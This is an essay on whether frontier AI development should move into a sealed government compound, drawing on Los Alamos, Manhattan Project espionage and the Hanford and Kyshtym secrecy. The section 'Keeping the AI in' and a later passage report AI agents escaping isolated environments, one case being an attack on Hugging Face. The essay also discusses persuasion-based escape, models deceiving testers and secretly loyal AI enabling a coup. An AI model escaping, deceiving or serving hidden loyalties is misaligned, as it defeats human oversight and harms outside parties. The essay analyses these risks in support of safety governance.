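If an outside idea takes three days to reach its first experiment instead of one, the laboratory as a whole slows less than threefold, because researchers can run other experiments while they wait and their colleagues' ideas aren't delayed. The delay does the most harm when something breaks and the fix is on the internet.

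Losing AI assistants would seriously hurt a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the new code, but a frontier laboratory can run its own assistant. Thiergart and colleagues propose an air-gapped network that supports training and internal use of models, and gives AI models confined environments for running experiments. The strictest rules, including the wait for code approval, apply to training and to the study of a model's inner workings, because both need direct access to the weights.

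Training an AI agent to use the web is harder offline. A compound can store copies of web pages, but a copied online shop can't deliver orders and a copied forum has no users to reply. Engineers would have to build working imitations of these sites, and an agent trained on them might do worse on the real web.

Thiergart and colleagues want screening of outside data to include human review, but training datasets are too large for people to read in full. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 375,000 years to read them. Reviewers could check only samples and text flagged by software. A site would import most of this text once, before it opened, so screening would mainly delay new data.

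Revenue from customers would be the hardest thing to replace. The largest technology companies are building data centres expecting that customers will eventually pay for them. Thiergart and colleagues argue that as a laboratory gets close to fully automating AI research, its models become worth more for doing research than as products. That may be true, but automated research earns nothing until somebody sells the results, so a sealed project would depend on public money until then.

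### An OpenAI model at Los Alamos

The nearest existing case is an OpenAI model installed on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced that the company would install one of its reasoning models there, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), OpenAI's representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of o3, then one of the company's best models, in locked metal briefcases. Neither account mentions training data or training code, so the laboratory apparently got a finished model without the means to make the next one.

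Researchers at Los Alamos share Venado with those at Livermore and Sandia, the other two main nuclear weapons laboratories. They use o3 from their desktop computers much as other people use a chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". OpenAI promised to review nuclear uses carefully, with safety advice from its researchers who hold security clearances.

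Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. The uses it listed include studies of ageing plutonium and defences against biological threats. Vox reports that the model is also used for weapons simulations, which draw on data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests. Some nuclear data is so sensitive that Los Alamos keeps it on physical media, off every accessible network, including those with no internet connection.

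Vox reports that the laboratory had always planned to move Venado behind this barrier, but that the move still cut off a number of research projects. That is a big reason Los Alamos is getting two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less secret science. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but by July the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 for full deployment. Some scientists may therefore wait two years or more for a replacement, unless they can get time on the laboratory's other machines.

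Neither Los Alamos nor Vox explains how OpenAI updates the model. Someone would presumably have to carry new weights in by hand, as happened with the old ones. OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public three weeks before Los Alamos announced that it was running o3. A model that is a few months old may be good enough for studying plutonium, but a few months could be the whole lead for an AI laboratory racing to build the best model in the world.

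The Pentagon already considers this sort of delay unacceptable. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, demanded the latest models within 30 days of public release. Pete Hegseth, who wrote the strategy, said the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and made this speed a primary criterion for buying models.

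One way to update faster is to let the developer run the system. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) describes an agreement under which OpenAI serves classified users only through the cloud, keeps control of its safety software, and has its own cleared engineers support the government. A cloud can be isolated from the public internet, so this arrangement can work without a connection to the outside world, but the company needs trusted staff inside.

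The need for government approval could slow updates further. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a memorandum that Trump signed in June requires agencies to make sure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify an AI system without prior approval if the armed forces depend on it. This protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its product in a dispute. But an update is also a modification, so every new version might need approval.

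### Running a model is easier than building the next one

Venado shows that a government laboratory can run a good model in isolation, but it is weak evidence that anyone could develop a frontier model that way, partly because the machine is so small. It does most of its AI work on 2,560 Nvidia chips, compared with 27 million in Berg and Ho's national project. Vox gives its speed as about 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, the efficiency Berg and Ho assume, Venado would need more than three years to repeat the largest training run known in mid-2025. It would probably take longer, since manufacturers often quote speeds for very imprecise arithmetic.

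More chips would fix a shortage of computing power, but a laboratory also needs the people and habits that produce new models. Los Alamos National Laboratory has run secure computers for eighty years and still had to get its model from a company. "We find ourselves not in a leadership role here," Aric Hagberg, who leads its computational sciences division, told Vox. The laboratory's August 2026 fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, still describes "frontier-class AI models" built from its own data as something that more investment would allow.

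The weapons laboratories have trained at least one model together inside their guarded sites. Sandia National Laboratories describes a prototype based on federated learning, in which each laboratory trains on its own data and the participants combine what the model has learned without pooling the data. This suits sites that can't easily share their secrets. It would be harder at frontier scale, because the updates can be about as large as the model, too large for links kept slow to protect the weights. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day by courier, though current methods often combine them every few seconds.

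The government's plans are also mostly about using AI rather than developing it. The June memorandum calls for high-security computing facilities to "run future AI systems at scale", and in May the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. These companies could go on developing their models in ordinary offices. That arrangement looks sensible for most of what the government wants from AI. The only reason to move development as well would be a belief that it needs to be hidden.

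### Selling answers without giving away the model

Even if a laboratory guards its weights perfectly, it can lose much of their value by letting outsiders query the model. In distillation, somebody asks a strong model a large number of questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. The second model can pick up many of the first one's abilities.

Surprisingly few answers from one model are enough to improve another. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that several smaller models became much better at reasoning after it trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. DeepSeek did nothing wrong, since it was copying its own model. But a popular AI service answers far more than 800,000 questions a day, and a customer trying to copy its model might be hard to spot if they spread their questions over many accounts. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested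 that R1 itself learned from the answers of o1, an OpenAI model.

Distillation has limits. The imitator needs a decent model to start with, the copy is usually worse than the original, and the imitator can't tell from the answers how the original was made. A developer can also hide part of the answer. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

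The weights themselves could also leak. Researchers have extracted parts of OpenAI models by sending queries through the ordinary paid service, though in the best-known case, from 2024, they recovered only the final layer of two small, old models. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to ensure that nobody can extract secrets from a model connected to the internet. He contrasted this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it.

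The Manhattan Project did not have this problem. Its only customer, the US government, mostly wanted to store the bombs. After Hiroshima, physicists everywhere knew that a bomb was possible, and fallout from later tests gave rivals some clues about design, but nobody could learn to build one just by watching explosions. A frontier model is useful because people can ask it questions, and each answer reveals a little of what the model has learned, which rivals can use to train their own.

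A sealed project therefore has to give up most customers or accept some leakage. It could serve only cleared users on classified networks, as at Los Alamos, which would greatly reduce both the risk of distillation and the project's income. It could also keep the model inside and sell what the model makes, such as a drug design or a new material. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the things a rival could exploit, but the formula for a drug is of little use for training a chatbot. However, drugs take years to test, and the project would have to pay for electricity in the meantime.

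### A sealed model and a public one

The obvious compromise is to keep the best model sealed and sell a weaker one. Thiergart and colleagues' rules would allow this, since they protect only models above a capability threshold that the developer chooses. Companies already test models internally before release, so a national project would make the existing gap between internal and public models longer and more deliberate. Customers would pay for the weaker model, and records of how they used it could go into the sealed site by one-way transfer.

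The public model must be far enough behind the project's best model that rivals can't distil nearly everything that matters, but not so far behind that nobody will pay for it. Private American laboratories would quickly outsell a project that offered last year's model, so the compromise works much better if the government has stopped them from competing. Even a monopoly at home would face Chinese models that anyone can download free. The public model would have to stay ahead of those, so the size of the gap would be limited by Chinese progress, which Washington doesn't control.

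Customer feedback would be less useful too. Customers find faults that the developers didn't think to look for, but they would be using the weaker public model. The sealed model might have different faults, which only a few cleared people would have the chance to notice. The project would also need engineers outside the compound who knew enough to build and repair the public model. Either those engineers would use the newest methods, which would then no longer be confined to the compound, or they would use only old ones, and the project would be paying two teams to do similar work.

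The split still seems the most plausible way to fund a sealed project without relying entirely on Congress. Los Alamos will have a similar split between two new supercomputers, one for secret work and one for more open science.

### The colloquium and the need to know

An isolated laboratory can make up for some of what it loses by letting its own people talk freely. Groves and Oppenheimer disagreed about how freely. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" and claimed it also made the work more efficient, because people stuck to their own jobs. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium because he thought the work went better when scientists discussed it outside their own groups.

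Groves was probably wrong about research, though he had a point about factory work. One of the best pieces of evidence comes from the computing room at Los Alamos, where the first computers were people, many of them scientists' wives, using desk calculators. In the autumn of 1943, according to Vox, the physicists Richard Feynman and Nicholas Metropolis raced them against IBM punched-card machines. The two sides were level for two days, until the people got tired.

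The army then sent technically trained young soldiers to run the machines without telling them what the numbers were for. Feynman recalled in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* that they solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project, they invented better procedures, worked at night without supervision, and solved nine problems in three months, which is nine times as fast. Feynman loved a good story and may have exaggerated. He had also taken over the group and changed how it worked, so the explanation can't deserve all the credit. Even a fraction of such a gain would matter a lot in a race.

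Compartmentalisation between sites also caused delays. The physicist Philip Abelson had been working for the Navy since 1941 on another way of enriching uranium, and the Army's project knew too little about his progress. By the spring of 1944, Oppenheimer had learned enough to suggest that Abelson's method could supply partly enriched uranium to the plants at Oak Ridge. Groves had a plant built within months. Ten years later he testified that not seeing this earlier was one of his greatest regrets. Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, blamed compartmentalisation for seriously delaying the bomb.

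The colloquium's effect on speed is harder to isolate. Historians generally think that open discussion helped Los Alamos, though nobody can say how many months it saved. Hawkins, in the laboratory's official history, valued the colloquium less for the information it provided than for the feeling of common effort. It may have helped in the summer of 1944, when experiments showed that the laboratory's simpler design would not work with plutonium. *Critical Assembly* (1993), a technical history of wartime Los Alamos by Lillian Hoddeson and colleagues, describes how Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within weeks around a much harder design. Scientists who knew the whole problem could presumably change jobs faster than those who knew only their own part.

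AI researchers need to see the whole problem too. An engineer who sees a training run go wrong may need to know about the data, the chips and the latest change to the method before she can guess why. A closed AI site would probably work best if it copied Oppenheimer, with strict controls at the gate and considerable openness inside. Combining an air gap with the strict compartments of RAND's highest security level would cut researchers off from each other as well as from the outside world.

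AI researchers also have more to lose from isolation than the bomb's designers did. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox that only a handful of people understood what was going on in the early nuclear days, while much of AI happens in the open. By 1943 most of the leading bomb physicists in the United States were already working on the project, so they could hear nearly all the news in their field at a Los Alamos colloquium. Researchers at a single AI laboratory today could not keep up with their field by talking only to each other.

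### Keeping the AI in

Some supporters of isolation, like Samuel Hammond, care more about stopping a dangerous model from getting out than about protecting it from people. An air gap should help, because the slow outgoing link that holds back a thief would also hold back a model that tried to copy itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against spies to overlap substantially with defences against misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend), though their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for such models.

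OpenAI's incident reports from 2026 describe AI agents that reached outside systems from environments meant to isolate them. These incidents are a good reason to distrust isolation that depends on software settings. They don't show that an air gap would fail, because the agents ran on machines with restricted outside connections rather than none.

Even with a true air gap, a model can influence the outside world through the researchers who read its answers, run its code and go home in the evening. In 2002 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in two text conversations and persuaded both of the people guarding him to let him out. This proves little about trained staff, because he never published the transcripts and the guards had nothing real at stake.

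A sealed project that sells what its model makes gives the model another way to affect the outside world. Someone has to check that each product, whether a drug design or a million lines of software, contains nothing hidden. If people can't keep up, they will be tempted to have another AI do the checking. A director could limit exports to what people can review, but would then lose much of the benefit of having built the model.

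Isolation is most useful early, while researchers are still finding out what a new model can do. They could test it for a few months before connecting it to anything. This wouldn't require them to live on the site or the whole company to move. Isolation becomes much harder to maintain once people want to use the model.

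## What did the closed cities leak, and what did they hide?

Governments built the nuclear closed cities mainly to keep secrets. The American sites kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, which had at least four spies inside Los Alamos and another at Oak Ridge. The American and Soviet governments were better at hiding harm from their own people. Families living downwind of the plutonium plants waited more than thirty years for an official account of radioactive releases.

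### Four spies and what they could see

Klaus Fuchs did the most damage because he had access to the most information. A German-born physicist, he helped design the gaseous diffusion plant that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, then joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British mission. As Carr explains in *Oscar Seborer* (2020), scientific staff could attend meetings across the laboratory, so Fuchs knew something about the work of every major group. He had been a Communist in Germany. British security officers had a report of this but cleared him anyway, and Groves accepted their assurance.

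Fuchs gave Moscow detailed information about weapon design, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history. After the war he also attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports. He returned to Britain in 1946 to work on its bomb and kept spying. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950.

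Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18, so investigators had little adult history to check. At 19 he decided to help the Soviet Union. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, suspects that youthful arrogance mattered as much as ideology. Hall passed on information about implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to set off a nuclear explosion. His account was less detailed than Fuchs's, but Moscow could use it to check what Fuchs had reported.

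David Greenglass was an Army machinist who had belonged to the Young Communist League, but his screening missed this. He knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how the laboratory cast them. His wife carried the information to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who gave it to Soviet intelligence.

George Koval was the only trained intelligence officer of the four. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, became a Soviet citizen and returned to America in 1940 as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. When the Army drafted him, he wrote that his parents were dead and invented jobs to cover his Soviet years. Nobody made more than a cursory check, according to a review of his biography published by the CIA (2021). The Army sent him to Oak Ridge in August 1944 to measure radiation, a job that gave him top-secret clearance and access to the whole complex.

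The following June, Koval moved to a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the bomb's trigger. He described the layout of both sites and methods of making polonium and plutonium. According to the biography, he saved the Soviets some slow and expensive experiments, but that claim relies partly on the spy agency's own documents and histories, and the agency has a strong motive to exaggerate its success.

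### Compartments worked better than surveillance

Compartmentalisation limited the damage. Oscar Seborer, a soldier whom historians identified as a fourth Los Alamos spy only in 2019, worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. Los Alamos gave technicians like him only the information they needed for their own tasks. Carr concludes that Seborer probably understood a few electronic components very well and knew little about the rest of the weapon. He considers Seborer's and Greenglass's information about equally valuable, and Fuchs's far more valuable than either.

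Limiting what each worker can see doesn't help much with AI researchers, who need to see the whole problem and so resemble Fuchs more than Greenglass. Koval's case raises a different problem because he worked in safety. Safety inspectors have to go everywhere, and those on an AI project would need much the same access.

Surveillance achieved less. The project's counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years to watch suspects. But Wellerstein points out that the phone-tapping and letter-opening did not catch any spies at Los Alamos.

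Agents stopped some Soviet espionage attempts at the Manhattan Project's laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, which had no closed town around them. They had suspects dismissed, or drafted into the Army and sent elsewhere. A fence evidently didn't make up for failing to detect what someone believed before he arrived, though this doesn't show that fences make spies harder to catch.

Most of the spies had volunteered for ideological reasons, and Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about each other. OSTI doubts that security officers could have prevented the spying, given how many educated Americans sympathised with communism. Vetting for debts or foreign relatives would have missed Hall. A modern volunteer might have no link to China and simply think it dangerous for only one country to have superintelligence, which is close to the reason Hall gave in old age for spying.

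The spies got their information out by leaving the sites. Koval met his handlers in New York while on leave, and Fuchs met his courier in Santa Fe. Banning leave and visits would have made this much harder. That is the best historical argument for Aschenbrenner's "reduced freedom to leave", although the sites would then have had even more trouble recruiting scientists.

### What was it worth to Moscow?

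OSTI estimates that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet device, tested in August 1949, had virtually the same design as the one the Americans tested in July 1945. If the estimate is right, stopping every spy would have extended America's four-year monopoly to at least five to five and a half years.

Wellerstein is more cautious about estimating how much time the spying saved. Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. Most of the effort in building a bomb goes into making the uranium or plutonium. Spies helped with some of that, but the Soviets had to work out most of it on their own. Even if they repeated every experiment, though, they knew which ones to try and roughly what results to expect, so it's quite believable that spying saved them a year or so.

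America also didn't know how much had leaked. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. An AI project could make the same mistake. If its leaders believed they were a year ahead, they might decide they had time for six months of safety testing, when a rival had copied their methods long before.

### Secrets small enough to remember

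The basic idea of implosion can be stated in one sentence. In 1956 a Los Alamos official, asked what Seborer could have learned, replied that anyone who knew even a little nuclear physics could have deduced it from the information around him. The details were harder to leak. Fuchs was valuable because he understood how the explosion squeezed the plutonium, which few people anywhere did.

After the war, many scientists argued that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. General Groves and others answered that a rival would still have to rediscover many manufacturing techniques, and that secrecy was worthwhile if it delayed the rival. Wellerstein sees some merit in both arguments because they assume different goals. Scientific facts can't be kept secret for long, but a short period of secrecy may be enough for a country that wants a lead of a few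 years.

AI has both kinds of secret. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Knowing that they worked presumably helped DeepSeek, whether or not it also learned from o1's answers. The practical knowledge of how to keep a huge training run from failing is more like Groves's tricks of manufacture, and a spy would need longer to collect it.

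Fuchs's designs were no use without plutonium, just as a stolen training method is no use without chips. Losing model weights would be worse, because they are the finished product. The bomb programme's record therefore supports spending heavily to protect weights. It also suggests that a government should expect some ideas to leak within a few years and count any delay as a benefit.

### Secrecy that worked

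Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but the authorities caught most of the agents quickly. German physicists heard rumours and suspected that the Allies were working on a bomb. Despite the project's size, they learned nothing more, and Japan's spies did no better.

Luck and loyalty both helped keep the Manhattan Project secret. The project's official history attributes discipline mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and less to threats of prosecution. When Protestant ministers in the South began preaching about the devastating energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Few Americans wanted to help Hitler, but the Soviet Union was an ally with many admirers.

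Officials also kept the project secret from most of Congress. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating wasteful military spending, started asking about a plant in Washington State. The Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he did. Truman learned the details only in April 1945, when he became president and had to decide what to do with the bomb. The secrecy continued after the war, when there was much less reason for it.

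### Radioactive gas over Washington State

On 2 December 1949, Hanford deliberately released radioactive gas in an experiment later known as the Green Run. The plant extracted plutonium by dissolving uranium fuel in acid, a process that let radioactive iodine escape. Operators normally left the fuel to cool for about 90 days first. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than 1/2,000 of it remained by then. For the Green Run they waited only 16 days, so a quarter of the iodine-131 was still there.

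The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. Later estimates put the release at about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, several hundred times as much as escaped from Three Mile Island in 1979. The weather was worse than the planners had hoped, and the cloud settled over nearby towns and drifted across much of eastern Washington. Nobody warned the residents. Iodine collects in the thyroid, and children who drink milk from cows on contaminated pasture usually get the largest doses. In December, though, many cows would have been eating stored feed.

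The public learned of the Green Run in 1986, when journalists and local campaigners got the Energy Department to release about 19,000 pages of Hanford records. The records also showed that the Green Run was a small part of the roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131 that Hanford had released by the early 1950s, mostly through ordinary operations. A large federal study later found no more thyroid disease among people with higher estimated doses than among those with lower ones, so the harm may have been smaller than residents feared. But for 37 years, residents didn't know they might have reason to move, change what their children drank, or see a doctor.

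### An explosion that was not on the map

The Soviet accident was much worse. On 29 September 1957, the cooling system failed on an underground tank of liquid waste at the plutonium plant beside Ozersk. The waste heated up, dried out and exploded. About 20 million curies of radioactive material escaped. Most fell near the plant, but the wind carried roughly a tenth of it some 300 kilometres to the north-east, over land where about 270,000 people lived.

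The wind mostly carried the radioactive plume away from Ozersk. The authorities moved around 1,100 people out of the worst-affected villages within about ten days, but took nearly two years to move some 10,000 in all. Many of them ate contaminated food in the meantime. The authorities didn't tell the villagers why they were being moved. A regional newspaper suggested that strange colours in the sky were the northern lights. The disaster is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because Ozersk was not on any public map.

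Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and some Western nuclear experts refused to believe him. The Soviet government admitted it in 1989. The CIA had known for years that something serious had happened but had not made it public. The closed-city system was meant to keep out foreign spies, but they knew more about the explosion than most of the people it had contaminated.

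### The operator and the censor

The cause was similar in both countries. The organisation that ran the plants also decided what the public could know about them. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission produced the plutonium, set its own safety rules and controlled the classification of nuclear information. Officials could usually find a genuine security reason for silence. For instance, the Soviets might have been able to work out how much plutonium Hanford was making from the amount of iodine in the air.

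The Atomic Energy Commission also kept some information secret for illegitimate reasons. In an April 1947 memo, it told staff not to release documents about experiments on humans if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. An outsider can't distinguish this kind of secrecy from the legitimate kind without reading the documents.

A closed AI project would have the same conflict of interest. Details of how a model deceived its testers or nearly escaped might help an enemy, and they would certainly embarrass the director. The public might also have fewer ways to learn of such failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. An air gap would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but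 there would have been no outside victim to report a failure that stayed inside the compound.

### The case for one government project

A closed site doesn't have to be the country's only AI project, but most plans to build one would merge the leading laboratories or tightly limit the others. The best argument for this is that somebody accountable would be in charge. In War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Both are individuals whose decisions could harm millions of people. But a chief executive answers to investors, while voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can start to remove him under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order.

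Gibbons doesn't conclude from this that the government should build AI itself. She wants oversight of everyone who develops it, and says people have legitimate doubts about how well the checks on a president work. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with a president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. Giving the president control of superintelligence as well would do little to reassure them.

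A lawful chain of command also helps only if the people at the top understand what they are commanding. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that the government started the bomb project, supervised it and understood the science, and that the opposite is true of AI. That gives wartime officials somewhat too much credit, but today's government would start further behind because most of the expertise is in companies.

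A single project could also be more careful. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could set one list of dangerous capabilities that would halt development, without worrying that a less careful competitor would ignore the list. Companies find it hard to commit to such limits. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards in February 2026, and Semafor linked the change to the company not wanting to slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a single project is a good idea.

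### The case against it

Forethought, a research organisation, is more sceptical in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It accepts that one project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies just as it could slow a single project. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies publish safety research to look responsible and have a motive to find fault with each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results.

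The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might widen the American lead, which would give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response and try harder to steal American work. Bureaucracy could also reduce the lead. And a president who had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause when the project was about to succeed.

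Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no domestic competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else weaker relative to it. A few people inside might even train AI systems with secret loyalties, so that the systems appear to serve the country but obey those few people. Secret loyalties could make a coup possible, and they would be easier to hide with fewer outside experts able to examine the models.

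Congress could try to prevent all this by letting companies compete to sell versions of the project's models, or by banning the project from lobbying and buying media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a project with enormous power could ignore them if it had no competitors to take its customers. Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" but stresses how uncertain this is.

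Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might become a kind of world government, it is more desirable for a coalition of democracies to lead it, under temporary rules. A coalition would spread power among several countries, but it would also mean vetting staff from all of them, and Fuchs got into Los Alamos as a member of the British mission.

The case against a single project looks stronger if the project is also closed. A single national laboratory would have no competitors, but if it were open, it would still have journalists nearby, academics using its models and employees who could describe their work at conferences. Moving it into a guarded compound would remove most of these outside checks too, and supporters would have to replace them with checks that work inside the compound.

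### Inspectors with clearances

Hastings-Woodhouse describes the most detailed replacement. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority over the project. Before each important step, such as starting a large training run or using a new model for research, the technical staff would have to present evidence that the step was safe. The board would need more than a simple majority to let them continue. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people responsible for meeting deadlines weren't also judging how dangerous the work was.

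Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A spy or saboteur could use this power to cause delays, but only short ones. The president could also order a halt. Because an air gap rules out a remote off switch, the order would go to a designated person on site, who would have no contact with the model in case it could persuade them to ignore the order.

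One model for the AI board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Congress created it in 1988, two years after the Hanford disclosures. Its record shows that outsiders with security clearances can inspect secret work for decades without revealing bomb designs. The department must admit the inspectors and respond to the board's recommendations, but it can reject those recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board's decisions to be binding, which would require a president unusually willing to give up power to sign the law.

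She also suggests a special inspector general, an official who could demand documents and investigate complaints. Inspectors general at large departments report to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a version without the sensitive parts. But they serve inside the executive branch, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night. He or a successor could just as easily dismiss the project's inspector to speed up the work.

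Each inspector is another person who knows the project's secrets, as Koval did. The project could reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the inspectors few, vetting them as strictly as the researchers, and showing them test results and incident records before showing them training methods. They could usually find out whether the model had tried to escape without knowing how to build it.

### Can Congress watch a secret laboratory?

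Congress learned from the war and in 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had a legal right to know what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing. The committee had much better access to information than Truman had during the war, but it became one of nuclear energy's most enthusiastic supporters. Its members got their information from the commission and gained influence as the programme grew. Downwind residents still didn't learn about the radioactive releases until 1986.

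A committee for AI would work better if it had its own cleared technical staff and heard directly from the safety board. Even so, members who learn of a danger in a classified briefing can't easily tell voters about it. Their main power would be over funding, and they would have to persuade colleagues to withhold it without explaining exactly why.

### Who could a whistleblower tell?

The Manhattan Project handled internal dissent badly. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly announced surrender terms. They sent it through official channels, and Truman never saw it. This supports the argument in a Common Dreams opinion piece that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent.

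Hastings-Woodhouse wants a process that has to reach a decision on each complaint. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, lets staff take a technical disagreement to a panel of three people, preferably from outside the staff member's chain of command. In an AI project, a representative could argue the case so that the person complaining stayed anonymous.

Legal protection is weaker. The government's whistleblower office says it is "untested" whether the law covers people who use such dissent channels. To be protected, contractors, who would probably do most of the work, have to report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about an AI model that hasn't yet done anything. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

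Researchers on a closed site would lose their jobs if the government revoked their clearances, and those who lived there would also lose their homes and their children's schools. Courts rarely second-guess these revocations, so people living on the site might keep quiet about mistakes even with excellent legal protection. Staff would probably report more mistakes if they could live in an ordinary town.

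### Evaluators who can leave

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working alongside a company's staff could see problems that the company might leave out of a published report.

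These promises are voluntary, and they might not survive a move into a government compound. The evaluators would need clearances, which the government could refuse or withdraw, and their findings might be classified. An evaluator at an ordinary company who thinks managers are hiding something can threaten to resign and say so publicly, subject to any confidentiality agreement, but in a compound, speaking publicly could be a crime.

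The government could preserve some of that independence by deciding in advance what the evaluators may publish. The evaluators might report every three months how many serious incidents had occurred, whether each model had passed its safety tests, and whether anyone had overruled them, without describing the methods. A rival would learn a little from these reports, perhaps that the project was in trouble, but so would the public.

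American rules already forbid officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, but agencies mostly police their own compliance. An AI project would need someone outside it, possibly the safety board or a court, with the power to release information about accidents over the director's objection, a protection Hanford's neighbours lacked in 1949.
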